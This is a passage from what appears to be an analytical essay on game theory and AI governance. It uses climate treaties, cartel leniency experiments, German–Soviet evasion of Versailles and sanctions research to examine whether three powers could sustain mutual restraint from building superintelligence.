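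Under the new definition, some games have no farsighted stable set. One example is the problem of Ann, Bella and Carol choosing roommates, in which each pair gives way to another. Ray and Vohra left open whether a farsighted stable set always exists when players can make side payments.

Their theorem assumes that what a coalition can earn does not depend on what outsiders do. This assumption fails in AI races, where two successful builders can ruin a third power that does nothing. Ray and Vohra note that the theory would need modifying for such games. The flaw they corrected does not affect the calculations in the three-power example, where each coalition can change only its own members' choices.

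### Replies to defection from a climate treaty

Economists who study climate treaties have argued since the 1990s about how outsiders reply to a defection. If one country leaves a treaty, the other members can keep cooperating without it or abandon the treaty. A model's assumption about which they will do can determine whether it predicts a treaty among all countries or only a few.

Suppose ten identical countries decide how much to cut their emissions. Cutting q costs a country q²/2 and benefits every country, including itself, by q. A country acting alone maximises its own payoff by cutting 1, while members of a coalition of k countries maximise their total payoff by cutting k each.

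| What the countries do | Country that leaves gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| All ten cooperate | – | 50 |
| One leaves and nine keep cooperating | 81.5 | 41.5 |
| One leaves and the other nine split up | 9.5 | 9.5 |

If the remaining nine keep cooperating, leaving raises a country's payoff from 50 to 81.5, since it benefits from their cuts and makes almost none of its own. If the nine split up, its payoff falls to 9.5.

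*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses the first assumption. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving while the rest continue, and no outsider would gain by joining. In the example, a member of a four-country treaty gets 14 and could get 15.5 by leaving, while a member of a three-country treaty gets 11.5 either way. The largest stable treaty therefore has three members, even if there were a hundred countries. Barrett's own models are richer, but they also imply that treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

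Chander and Tulkens, in *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities* (1997), assumed that when a group of countries leaves a treaty, the remaining countries split up and each acts in its own interest. Their solution, the gamma-core, is the set of treaties that no group would gain by leaving under that assumption. In the example, a group of s countries that left would get s²/2 + 10 − s each, which is at most 41.5. Every such group does better by staying, so the full treaty of ten is in the gamma-core. When countries differ, Chander and Tulkens use transfers to keep everyone in, with those that suffer most from pollution helping to pay for other countries' cuts.

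The reply assumed in the gamma-core is milder than the one in the beta-core, where outsiders may do whatever hurts the defectors most, but it still leaves the outsiders worse off. If one country leaves, the other nine get 41.5 each by continuing to cooperate and 9.5 each by splitting up. Barrett later objected that such a threat is not credible.

Chander and Tulkens (2005), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, answered that the threat is rational for farsighted countries. The nine split up because they expect the defector to come back, and then everyone gets 50. Chander (2003), in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, had already developed this argument for coalitions that can freely merge and break apart. The argument has the same form as the chain in the three-power example, where C joins the race to end it. Chander and Tulkens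 accepted that the others might reasonably tolerate the departure of a country too small to matter much.

Barrett's type of model does not always produce a small coalition either. In *A Theory of International Co-operation*, Barrett (1998) found that full cooperation can be impossible among three countries for some problems and possible among 200 for others. In *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, Karp and Simon (2012) observe that the consensus that stable coalitions are small rested on examples with particular formulas. Chander and Tulkens also object to models with identical countries, such as the example above.

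Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, find that coalitions can be large if their members cooperate only partially. In the example, a treaty of all ten countries is just stable if each member goes only two-ninths of the way from the cut it would make alone to the cut that is best for the coalition. This holds even if the others would carry on without a defector. Each country cuts 3 instead of 10 and gets 25.5, about half of what full cooperation would give but more than any country gets from the three-country treaty. An AI arrangement that banned only the most dangerous kinds of research might keep more members for the same reason.

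A defector from a climate treaty benefits if the remaining members keep cutting emissions, but if A builds AI alone while B and C keep cooperating, they strike A's project and A gets 0. Staying together is therefore the stronger response to a lone AI defector, and splitting up would be dangerous because B could get 4 by joining A. If A and B defect together, only C remains, so there is no coalition to split up. The main lesson from the climate models is then that the result depends on what C is expected to do.

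### Leads that no reply can undo

All these arguments assume that the outsiders have time to respond, which might not be true of superintelligence. Suppose that once two powers have built, the third can no longer start a project and nobody can reverse the result. The chain of replies that led back to restraint can then no longer begin. Foresight now undermines restraint, because A and B can foresee that they will go from 3 to 4 and stay there. All-restrain therefore drops out of the largest consistent set and of every farsighted stable set, and the only outcomes that remain stable are those in which at least two powers have built.

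Most real cases would fall in between. Let r be the probability that C builds before A and B's lead becomes irreversible, and suppose that if C does, the race continues with all three building. A and B each expect r + (1 − r)v from defecting, so C's reply deters them if r is at least (v − 3)/(v − 1).

| Value of building as a pair, v | Chance of a timely reply needed to deter the pair |
|---|---|
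| 4 | 33% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 30 | 93% |

This calculation assumes that the race does not end in a new agreement. If C's reply led all three back to restraint, as it does in the farsighted stable set, A and B would get 3 when C replied in time and 4 when it did not. They would then risk nothing by defecting, so any doubt about C's speed would make defection worthwhile. The return to restraint that makes restraint farsightedly stable therefore also weakens deterrence, which is more effective if A and B expect the race to be hard to stop.

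Farsighted stability also ignores gains made along the way, because it counts only the final outcome. One such gain is the 81.5 that a country gets after leaving the ten-country climate treaty, until the others split up. Ray and Vohra acknowledge that when such payoffs matter, a better model would add them up as they arrive. For two AI powers, even a temporary lead could be worth a great deal if they used it to steal research or weaken C's defences.

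C must also know that it needs to reply. Chwe's players act publicly, but A and B would have strong reason to hide a joint project until C could no longer match it. C might still have time, since Hendrycks and Khoja estimate that an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. But C could use that time only if it already had the chips, the researchers and a model not far behind theirs.

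A power that has kept to a restraint arrangement may have none of these. The more thoroughly C has complied, the longer it would take to build and the less A and B need to fear its reply. C could keep a programme in reserve, but A and B might reasonably see that as preparation for C's own defection.

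## Whether partners in defection can trust each other

If C has complied so thoroughly that it cannot respond in time, restraint depends on whether A and B stay together long enough to finish their joint defection. Strong equilibrium assumes they will whenever the plan benefits both. Coalition-proof equilibrium assumes they will unless one of them would do better by backing out, which in the three-power example requires w to be greater than v. Either assumption could be wrong. People sometimes keep promises they would gain by breaking, and they sometimes abandon plans that would benefit everyone because each fears the others will back out.

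### What people do with a private channel

Moreno and Wooders (1998), in *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, paid people to play the coin game from the earlier story about two burglars and a guard. Each player chose a circle or a square. If all three chose the same figure, the Blue and Red players earned $7.50 each and the White player earned nothing. Otherwise White earned $15 and the other two earned nothing. Before choosing, the players had 15 minutes to exchange typed messages, and each pair had a private channel. Nobody knew who the others were, so a player could not credibly promise a side payment.

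The theories differ on how often Blue and Red should choose the same figure and how often they should win.

| | Blue and Red match | Blue and Red win |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, no randomising | 100% | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium, each player randomises alone | 50% | 25% |
| Coalition-proof equilibrium with shared lotteries | 100% | 50% |
| Observed in 69 plays | 86% | 45% |

Coalition-proof equilibrium with shared lotteries fits the results best. Blue and Red matched in 59 of the 69 plays and won 31, which is not significantly different from half. Moreno and Wooders firmly rejected every mixture of the Nash equilibria.

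Most of the ten failures seem to have come from confusion. In four, one partner seems to have suggested a last-minute change and left the other unsure what to do. In three, a player chose a different figure from the one agreed, although neither partner could gain by it. Practice helped a great deal. When other groups played three times, with new partners each time, Blue and Red failed to match only once in the second and third plays, which totalled 40.

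This is good evidence against the single-defector test, which leaves out the possibility of two players planning against a third over a private channel. It shows little about betrayal, because Blue and Red always won or lost together. *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* (2000) describes experiments with two-player games that have several stable outcomes. Without communication, players settled on an outcome that was worse for both, and non-binding talk moved them towards the better one. A and B are in a similar position when w is 2, since building together and restraining together are both stable for them while C restrains.

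### Cartels and the first to confess

Firms in a cartel have a much stronger reason to betray each other. They agree to keep prices high, but each can profit by secretly undercutting the others, and none can enforce the agreement in court because it is illegal. Competition authorities add to the temptation with leniency programmes, which waive penalties for the first member to confess.

*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways to deter a crime that needs partners. The authorities can make the crime unprofitable, which in the three-power example means pushing v below 3. They can make betrayal more rewarding than loyalty, which means raising w above v. Or they can make each partner afraid that the other will betray it, even though both would do better if both stayed loyal. Strong equilibrium and coalition-proof equilibrium do not account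 for this fear.

Bigoni and colleagues had 256 students in Rome play competing firms. Pairs of students set prices over many rounds, and before each round they could choose to discuss prices, which counted as forming a cartel. Each firm earned 100 points a round at competitive prices and 180 at the best joint price. A firm that undercut the joint price could earn 296 and leave its partner with 20.

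In the most revealing version, the fine for price-fixing was 1,000 points but the authority had no chance of detecting a cartel by itself, so the only danger was a partner's report. With leniency, attempts to form a cartel were nearly 50 percentage points less common than when price-fixing was legal, and 26 percentage points less common than under the same fine without leniency, when a player who reported also had to pay. Players had reason to fear a report, since with leniency all 20 players who undercut an agreed price also reported the cartel. Without leniency, only one in 186 did.

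The size of the fine mattered more than the risk of an inspection. Raising the chance of detection by the authority from 0 to 2 per cent reduced attempts by only 2.9 points, which could easily be random variation. Cutting the fine to 200 while raising the chance of detection to 10 per cent, which left the expected fine unchanged, increased attempts by 9.3 points.

Some cartels survived leniency. Students who formed one despite the risk of betrayal charged an average price of 7.93, compared with 4.87 among those who discussed prices legally. The competitive price was 3 and the best joint price was 9. Perhaps only pairs who trusted each other formed cartels. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, also found that leniency deterred cartels but made the surviving ones more stable, and suggest that players foresaw how far prices would fall after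 a report. When the experimenters paid informers a reward instead of just sparing them the fine, prices fell to the competitive level.

Real cartels are harder to study because researchers see only the ones that authorities catch. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, therefore predicted how the number of discoveries should change over time if leniency works, then compared the prediction with every American cartel indictment and information report over 20 years. Discoveries peaked after the United States expanded its programme in 1993 and then fell, which Miller concludes is consistent with leniency exposing existing cartels and deterring new ones. Brenner (2009) found no evidence that the European Union's 1996 programme made collusion harder, but his data ended in 2003, soon after the EU had revised the programme.

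More recent figures are hard to interpret. Leniency applications fell by 58 per cent between 2015 and 2021 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to the OECD's *The future of leniency programmes* (2023). A later OECD review of enforcement between 2015 and 2024 notes that a decline in activity could mean either that firms are breaking the law less often or that authorities are catching fewer of those that do.

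Leniency also depends on an authority strong enough to punish the partner who stays silent. A government has that power over an AI company, but two great powers planning to build together may not believe that anyone could punish either of them. A promise of immunity would then give neither a reason to report the other.

### How much trust a joint defection needs

Bigoni and colleagues measure the trust a cartel requires by how likely a partner must be to stay loyal for joining to be worthwhile. The same calculation works for A and B. Suppose C restrains and A thinks B will build with probability p. If A builds, it gets 4 when B builds too and 0 when B backs out, for an average of 4p. If A restrains, it gets 2 when B builds and 3 when B backs out, for an average of 2p + 3(1 − p). Building is at least as good for A when p is at least 60 per cent.

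In general, if a builder gets L when its partner backs out, the required confidence is (3 − L)/(3 − L + v − w), provided v is greater than w.

| v | w | Payoff to a builder whose partner backs out, L | Confidence needed to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 60% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0 | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | −15 | 90% |
| 30 | 2 | 0 | 10% |

All-restrain fails the coalition-proof test in every row because v is always greater than w. But A might well defect if it needed 60 per cent confidence in B and hold back if it needed 90 per cent. A planner who cannot raise w above v can therefore still discourage joint defection by raising w part of the way, or by punishing a lone builder more severely. In the cartel experiment, a large fine likewise deterred people even when only their partner could expose them.

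Talking would help A and B less when w is 3.5 than when it is 2. When w is 2, a partner that secretly meant to restrain would want the other to restrain too, because it would then get 3 instead of 2. It would have no reason to lure the other into building with a false promise, so a promise to build is believable. When w is 3.5, B gains if A builds, whatever B intends to do. B would therefore promise to build whether or not it meant to, so A learns nothing from the promise.

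A large prize makes trust almost unnecessary. If each partner expects a payoff of 30 from superintelligence, A should build even if it thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that B will build too. A builder whose partner backs out would have to receive a payoff of −249 to raise the required chance back to 90 per cent. Few threats short of nuclear war come close to that, and a state that made such a threat might not carry it out.

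### How large a reward can safely be

Once w is above 4, each partner does better by backing out, even if it is certain that the other will build. Dividing the gains differently would not keep both partners in the plan, because A and B have only 8 to share and each would need more than 4 to stay.

But a reward can be too large. If w is above 4.5, all three powers could gain by staging a violation and sharing the proceeds. At a w of 5, they would have 10 to share, compared with 9 from restraint. The safe range for w is therefore above 4 and at most 4.5.

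Two powers could also stage a violation without telling the third. One would build, the other would help stop it, and they would divide the second power's reward. They would gain only if w were above 6, their combined payoff from restraint, so the limit of 4.5 on w already rules this out.

A leniency programme would reward only the partner who backs out and informs. C, the power that was never part of the plot, would still get the ordinary 2 for helping to stop it. The informer's total payoff, y, must exceed 4 to break the pair. All three powers together would gain from staging a violation if y + 2 were more than 9, and a pair would gain if y were more than 6, so y can be as high as 6 without giving either group a reason to stage one.

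| Who receives the reward | Safe range when v = 4 | Largest v for which a safe reward exists |
|---|---|---|
| Every power that restrains | above 4, at most 4.5 | just under 4.5 |
| Only the informer | above 4, at most 6 | just under 6 |

Paying only informers leaves more room for error, though neither scheme can break a pair that expects 30 each from building.

These upper limits apply when the reward money comes from outside the three powers. If it comes from a deposit that the failed builder forfeits, a staged violation moves money from one conspirator to another, and their total stays at 4. Rewards could then be as large as the deposits allowed. With a prize of 30, though, each power would have to deposit something almost as valuable as superintelligence, and a successful pair might be able to take its deposits back.

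Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015), in *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders*, show that when authorities link leniency across products, firms may have reason to form "sacrificial cartels" in less valuable products and confess to them, making convictions for the valuable ones less likely. Two AI powers might similarly expose a small illegal training run to draw inspectors away from a larger one. Marx and colleagues suggest that authorities could profile cartels in response, and AI inspectors could likewise treat a convenient confession as a reason to look harder elsewhere.

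Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* discusses proposals to reward the first cartel member or manager who brings hard evidence of an undetected cartel. Paying individuals seems promising for AI. A government may expect an enormous benefit from superintelligence, but an engineer on the project will receive only a tiny part of it, so a reward far below v could be enough to persuade the engineer to report the project. The report would still achieve nothing unless somebody acted on it.

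### Fear of the next purge

Partners who succeed in building together still have to deal with each other afterwards. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), which models how ruling groups form when nobody can make binding promises. Each person has a certain amount of power. A group within the ruling coalition can remove all the other members if it holds more than half of the coalition's total power. Removed members never return, and those who remain divide the benefits in proportion to their power.

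Suppose three people have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two could remove the third, and both would then have a larger share of the power. But the stronger of the two would hold more than half of what remained and could then remove the weaker. The weaker partner foresees this and refuses to join, so all three stay. This is close to the logic of coalition-proof equilibrium, since a plot succeeds only if no smaller plot would follow it.

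If a fourth person with a power of 10 joins, the original three have 12 of the total of 22, so they can remove the newcomer. They can trust one another afterwards because each would again fear being the next one removed. The newcomer loses everything despite being the most powerful, and can't prevent it because anyone who helped the newcomer remove the others could then be removed too.

Joint defection can become easier when partners are less able to betray each other. In the earlier example of three people with powers of 3, 4 and 5, this happens if a group now needs more than 60 per cent of the power to remove the others. In a coalition of 4 and 5, the stronger partner holds only 56 per cent of the coalition's power and cannot remove the weaker. The two can therefore trust each other, and with 75 per cent of the total power they can remove the third person. Secure data centres, which Mazarr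 recommends for preventing a first strike, could have the same effect, because they would protect A and B from each other as well as from C.

In the three-power example, fear of a later purge can deter a partner from defecting. B refuses to build if it puts the chance that A will eventually overpower it and leave it with 0 above 25 per cent. With a prize of 30, B would refuse only if it put that chance above 90 per cent.

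Evenly matched partners are harder to deter. Suppose A and B both expect to fight over the prize, and each has an even chance of winning all 8. Their average payoff is still 4, the same as if they shared it peacefully, so the prospect of a fight does not by itself deter them. It would deter them if they expected the fight to destroy more than a quarter of the prize, or if they cared more about avoiding ruin than about doubling their gains. Both conditions seem likely to hold for governments armed with superintelligence, but they are assumptions about how governments weigh risks, and a leader who felt sure of winning might ignore those risks.

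Dictatorships provide some evidence about how long such partnerships last. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) cite a finding that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and that about a third involved overt violence. Promises among rulers therefore have a poor record, but people still joined plots, presumably because they thought they could protect themselves or would be worse off staying out.

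*Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) focuses on supporters' difficulty in trusting a new leader. One remedy is for the leader to leave supporters strong enough to bring him down together if he cheats any of them. Similarly, the stronger of A and B could leave the weaker able to wreck their joint project, but a state that expects to dominate the world might be reluctant to do this.

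### How Germany and the Soviet Union evaded Versailles

Germany and the Soviet Union kept up a secret partnership for more than a decade, though they had little reason to like each other. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and barred Germany from making aircraft, tanks, submarines, heavy artillery or chemical weapons. Only Germany was breaking the treaty, because the Soviet Union had not signed it, but Germany could hardly have tested banned weapons on the scale it did without Soviet territory to hide them in.

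The historian Ian Ona Johnson, in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, describes how German firms built and ran factories on Soviet territory under contracts that started in July 1921. Germany also leased an airfield at Lipetsk from 1925, and the two armies later opened joint bases for chemical weapons and tanks. Germany got trained officers, new tactics and dozens of aircraft prototypes, while the Soviet Union got capital, engineers and access to German designs. Soviet tank production rose from 26 in 1928 to 3,121 in 1932, and by the eve of the Second World War most Soviet tank and chemical weapons production relied on factories that German firms had built, managed or equipped.

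The partners did cheat. According to *Sowing the Wind*, a shorter account by the same historian in War on the Rocks, the Soviet air force stole German blueprints when it was dissatisfied with what the Germans shared. But the exchange came in small instalments, and either side could stop if it felt it was getting too little, so occasional thefts were not worth ending the partnership over. Both also wanted to destroy Poland, which lay between them and had taken land from each.

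The partnership even survived being exposed by an informer. In December 1926 the owner of the aircraft company Junkers, which had lost heavily on its factory near Moscow, leaked details to members of the German parliament. The *Manchester Guardian* published the story and the German government fell. Britain and France did nothing, and in January 1927 the Allied inspectors left Germany at Britain's request. *Sowing the Wind* explains that British leaders tended to sympathise with Germany and that France could not act alone. The secret work expanded after a short pause.

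In terms of the three-power example, exposing the plan did not raise w. Neither government could expect a reward for confessing, and both had reason to fear exposure. The German army worried that the Allies might occupy the country, and the Soviet leaders did not want foreign communists to learn that they were working with officers who had crushed revolutions in Germany.

Most of the bases closed in 1933 because Hitler felt strong enough to rearm openly. The two countries resumed military cooperation in 1939, when they agreed to divide eastern Europe between them, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. By then nearly 20 years had passed since the first contract, and the treaty's limits had long been meaningless. Partners in defection can therefore cooperate long enough to destroy an agreement even if one eventually betrays the other.

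One case is little evidence of how often such partnerships succeed, and historians are more likely to know about the ones that achieved something. But the case is still a serious problem for anyone who expects mutual suspicion to keep two AI powers from working together.

### Sharing a decisive AI lead

AI partners could also exchange benefits in instalments, with one supplying chips, for example, and the other research. This arrangement could break down at the last instalment if whoever controlled the finished system could dominate everyone else. Suppose a partner that tries to seize the whole project gets 8 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It prefers seizing to a peaceful share of 4 when its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If moving first gives either partner better than even odds, both have reason to strike first, even if each would otherwise have been content to share.

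Software is at least easier to divide than territory. Both partners could keep a copy of the same model, though the one with more chips would get more out of it and could improve its copy faster. They could also encrypt the model and split the key so that neither could run it alone, much as in the secret-sharing schemes that Abraham and colleagues study. But they would have to decrypt the model to use it, and the partner that controlled the building where they did so might be able to keep an unencrypted copy.

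The history of the atomic bomb gives a junior partner reason to distrust a senior one. Britain and the United States pooled their research during the Second World War, but an American law of 1946 cut Britain off from most of it, even though the two were close allies. Britain suffered nothing worse than exclusion and had time to develop its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. A junior partner shut out of a superintelligence project might not have six years to catch up.

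Outsiders could look for worrying signs that two powers had solved this problem, such as giving each other copies of their best models instead of access that the owner could switch off, placing their chips so that neither could run the project alone, or letting each other's inspectors live in their data centres. Partners who each kept the final stages of research from the other would probably be easier to split. None of these signs would be conclusive, since the German and Soviet armies shared bases for years while each planned for its own ends.

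An experiment could test the trust between A and B more directly. Groups of three could play the three-power example for money, with different values of w and private channels like those Moreno and Wooders used. If pairs that build together at a w of 2 hesitate at 3.5, fear of betrayal accounts for much of their hesitation, and even modest rewards for backing out would make restraint safer. If pairs still build together at 4.4, they are keeping promises even though they would earn more by breaking them. Planners would then be unwise to rely on coalition-proof equilibrium and would need restraint to pass the stricter test of strong equilibrium.

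## Whether the enforcers hold together

An enforcer can join a defection without building anything. If A builds and B agrees not to strike, both have broken the arrangement, even though inspectors would find no violation in B's laboratories. The three-power example leaves this out because its strikes are automatic. If striking is a choice, a builder can pay an enforcer to hold back, or the enforcers may agree among themselves that punishment would do them more harm than good.

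### Paying one enforcer not to strike

Suppose A builds alone, and B and C must both strike to stop it. If both strike, A gets 0 and the others get 2 each, as before. If A's project succeeds, A gets a prize worth g and the others get 0. A offers B a payment t to do nothing.

If they make the deal before A builds, each gives up the 3 it would get from restraint. B gains if t is more than 3, and A gains if g − t is more than 3, so both can gain whenever g is more than 6. If g is 8, a payment of 4 leaves each with 4, the same as they would get by building together when v is 4.

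The smallest payment B will accept falls once A has built, because universal restraint is no longer possible and B compares the payment with the 2 it would get by striking. A needs only one of the two enforcers, so it can make them compete for the payment. If A expects to pay little more than 2, it will build without any prior deal whenever g is above 5. B then ends up with about 2, less than it had under restraint.

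If one strike is enough to stop the project, A has to buy both enforcers.

| Strikes needed to stop A | When A makes the deal | Enforcers A must pay | Minimum payment to each | A gains if g is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Before building | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Two | After building | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| One | Before building | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| One | After building | 2 | 2 | 7 |

Spare enforcement capacity therefore makes bribery more expensive. If there were ten powers and any four could stop a project, a lone builder would face nine enforcers and have to bribe six of them. But a prize of 30 is well above every threshold in the table, and even six bribes of 2 each would cost only 12.

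Spare capacity also gives each enforcer a reason to leave the work to another. Suppose one strike is enough, the power that strikes gets 2, and a power that holds back while the other strikes gets 3. If B and C cannot agree who should act, there is an equilibrium in which each strikes with probability two-thirds, so one time in nine neither strikes. A prize of 8 is then a poor gamble for A, worth less than 1 on average, but a prize of 30 is worth 3.3, slightly more than restraint. B and C can avoid the problem by deciding in advance who strikes first.

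### Whether the bribe would hold

A and B have trouble trusting each other here too. B could not rely on a promise of payment once A had superintelligence, so A would have to pay in advance. B could then keep the money and strike anyway, which gives it t + 2 instead of t. The plan benefits both, so restraint is not a strong equilibrium. But B would break the plan, so the plan is not self-enforcing and does not count against restraint under the coalition-proof test.

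A could get round this by giving B something that makes A's success less threatening. Suppose A gives B a working copy of its model at each stage of training, along with enough chips to run it. If B then expects a payoff of more than 2 if A succeeds, it prefers to let the project finish, and A no longer has to rely on B's word. Inspectors looking for bribes should therefore worry more about shared models than about money.

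### Agreeing to forgive

If a punishment hurts everyone and the players can all agree to drop it, nobody has to bribe the enforcers. Farrell and Maskin think it is inconsistent to assume that players can negotiate cooperation at the start but cannot do so again after a breach.

Their remedy is a condition called weak renegotiation-proofness. It applies to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a plan that no single player would want to abandon at any point, even after a breach. Such a plan is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads the players into one continuation when they would all prefer another continuation of the same plan. Bernheim and Ray developed the idea independently in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games* (1989).

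The condition allows punishment only if someone other than the offender is at least as well off punishing as forgiving. Farrell and Maskin show that, for two patient players, a pair of payoffs can survive renegotiation if each player can be punished in a way that meets two requirements. During the punishment, the offender must get less than usual, even by resisting as profitably as possible, and the other player must get at least as much as usual. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found a mistake in one step of the proof, but these requirements are still sufficient.

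The prisoner's dilemma described earlier has such a punishment. A player who cheats must then cooperate for one round while the other defects. The other player gets 1 in that round, compared with 0.6 from mutual cooperation, and so does not want to forgive. The cheater gains 0.4 in one round and loses 0.6 in the next, so the threat deters cheating if each round counts at least two-thirds as much as the one before.

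In the three-power example, a fine would work in a similar way. If A builds and fails, it could pay B and C 1.5 each in the next round while all three restrain. B and C would each get 4.5 instead of 3, so they would have no reason to let A off. A trade ban that cost B and C money would give them a reason to forgive A. This favours fines, although a state that has just broken one agreement may have to be forced to pay.

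Weak renegotiation-proofness is a modest requirement. Repeating a one-shot Nash equilibrium forever always satisfies it, however bad that equilibrium is, because the plan contains nothing better to switch to. The players might still think of a better plan. Farrell and Maskin also define a strong version that accounts for such alternatives, but some games have no equilibrium that meets it.

### Barrett's limit on the size of a treaty

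In *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1999), the temptation to forgive defectors limits how many countries can sustain a treaty. Barrett's 1994 model has a different mechanism, in which countries stay outside the treaty because the members will carry on without them.

Suppose N identical countries each choose whether to cooperate, and z of them do. A country that defects gets bz, and one that cooperates gets dz − c, where c is the cost of cooperating. Each country always does better by defecting, although all would gain if all cooperated. Under the treaty's strategy, called Getting-Even, a country that defects for one round must cooperate in the next while all the others defect.

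During that round, each of the others gets b, because only the offender is cooperating. If they forgave the offender and everyone cooperated, each would get dN − c. They are willing to punish only if b is at least dN − c, which gives the limit

N ≤ (b + c)/d.

The working-paper version, *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998), includes an example in which b and d are 3 and c is 4. The limit is then 7/3, so only two countries can sustain full cooperation.

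| Countries in the treaty | Each enforcer gets by punishing | Each enforcer gets by forgiving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 26 |

Punishing is worth the same to each enforcer however many countries belong, but returning to full cooperation is worth more with every added member. In another of Barrett's examples, b and d are 1 and c is 149, and 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but each gains only 1 from the treaty. Barrett concludes that large treaties can achieve full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it.

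Barrett considers what happens if respect for international law makes every country comply with the treaties it signs. The limit becomes (c + d)/d, which is the same as before when b and d are equal and only a little higher otherwise. Countries that always comply can still refuse to sign, and deterring refusal takes the same kind of threat.

The formula does not apply directly to AI. Barrett's enforcers punish by polluting or by withholding some other public good, so they get that good back when they forgive the offender. B and C, by contrast, strike to avoid being at A's mercy. While A's project is running, they get 0 from tolerating it and 2 from striking, so they have a strong reason to strike.

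B and C no longer have that reason once they have wrecked the project. Further punishment, such as years of trade sanctions, would cost them money without protecting them from any immediate threat. Yet deterrence may need that punishment. If RAND's first response to MAIM was right that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having it sabotaged, the strikes alone barely deter it. B and C would then reliably carry out the strikes, which are the part of the threat that deters least, and Barrett's argument would apply to the further punishment.

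### Public and secret payments

Ali and Liu's scheme deters a group by punishing one of its members. The others can defeat it by compensating that member through side payments, but only if the payments are secret.

In their example, a firm buys ten units a month from two suppliers. Each unit is worth $1 to the firm and costs nothing to make. Either supplier could provide all ten, so the firm can make them compete, and in a single month it keeps the whole $10. In the long run, the suppliers might hope for an arrangement that gives the firm $4 and each of them $3.

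The danger is that the firm and one supplier will cut out the other supplier and share its $3. If everyone can see what the two pay each other, the response can depend on who gained.

- If the firm takes less than $4 in the month of the side deal, the others ignore it. The firm has lost money and has no reason to do it again.
- If the firm takes $4 or more, the suppliers get nothing from then on. The first supplier has received at most $6 for one month, which averages out to $2 a month when each month counts two-thirds as much as the one before. That is less than the $3 it gave up.

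Whatever the split, one of the two loses. But if the split is secret, the excluded supplier knows only that a side deal took place. If it responds by ending the arrangement, the firm can give the first supplier all $10 in the first month, worth an average of $3.33, and keep everything from the next month on, worth an average of $6.67, so both gain. Ali and Liu prove that no other response would save the arrangement, because a pair that can pay each other in secret can always secure as much in total as if it were a single player.

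The same reasoning applies to a builder, A, and a bribed enforcer, B. Everyone can see that B did not strike, but the other powers may not know what B received. If the payment is public, they can work out which of the two would be easier to turn against the deal and direct the punishment at that one. If it is secret, they have to make the deal unprofitable for A and B combined.

In the three-power example, with v at 4 and w at 2, universal restraint can survive secret payments because C can hold A and B to a total of 4 by building. An unequal arrangement might not. Suppose C demanded tribute for its restraint and ended up with 6 a round, leaving A and B with 1.5 each. Patient powers could sustain this arrangement if all payments were public, because the others can hold any single power to 1. Secret payments would make it unsustainable, because A and B could secure 4 by acting together and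 the arrangement gives them only 3 in total. A planner who expects secret deals should therefore avoid leaving any pair of members with a poor share.

Ali and Liu assume that a payment is worth as much to the recipient as it costs the payer. Bribes between states are often worth less to the recipient, since some, such as security guarantees, cannot be spent like money. This makes secret deals somewhat harder to arrange than the theory implies. Even so, an arrangement that inspects data centres but ignores loans, chip shipments and technology transfers between its members, which could be bribes, would miss much of the information it needs.

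### What sanctions show

Economic sanctions provide the largest record of countries trying jointly to punish another country. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues (2007), covers 204 episodes that began between 1914 and 2000. They score both the policy result and the sanctions' contribution to it from 1 to 4, multiply the two scores, and count 9 or more as a success. By that measure, 34 per cent of the episodes succeeded. The scores depend heavily on judgement. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape re-examined the 40 cases counted as successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five.

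Early studies found, surprisingly, that sanctions worked less often when more countries cooperated. Daniel Drezner's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000) traced this to coalitions that fell apart after forming. Cooperation was counterproductive unless an international organisation supported the sanctions, because members of informal coalitions went back to trading with the target. Enforcers can be expected to defect in this way if each bears its own costs and the target keeps offering business.

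A larger dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005 and includes threats that countries never carried out. Using an earlier version, Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan (2009) found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones, contrary to the early studies. They too found that international institutions helped.

Including threats matters because the most effective ones never lead to sanctions. Suppose a united coalition threatens 100 targets and 50 give in. It then imposes sanctions on the other 50 and succeeds with ten. A study of imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 20 per cent, even though the coalition changed the behaviour of 60 of the 100 targets. Countries may also look for partners mainly when they expect a target to resist, which would make coalitions look weaker than they are. Threats made in private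 are missing even from the larger dataset.

Barrett describes a dispute over why countries comply with treaties. Abram and Antonia Chayes observed that the power to impose sanctions is "rarely granted by treaty, rarely used when granted", and took this as a sign that countries comply for other reasons. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that countries mostly sign treaties that ask little of them, so high compliance is weak evidence of what would happen under a demanding one. An agreement not to build superintelligence would be about as demanding as any treaty, so its members should not be much reassured by the general record of compliance.

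### Chip controls on China

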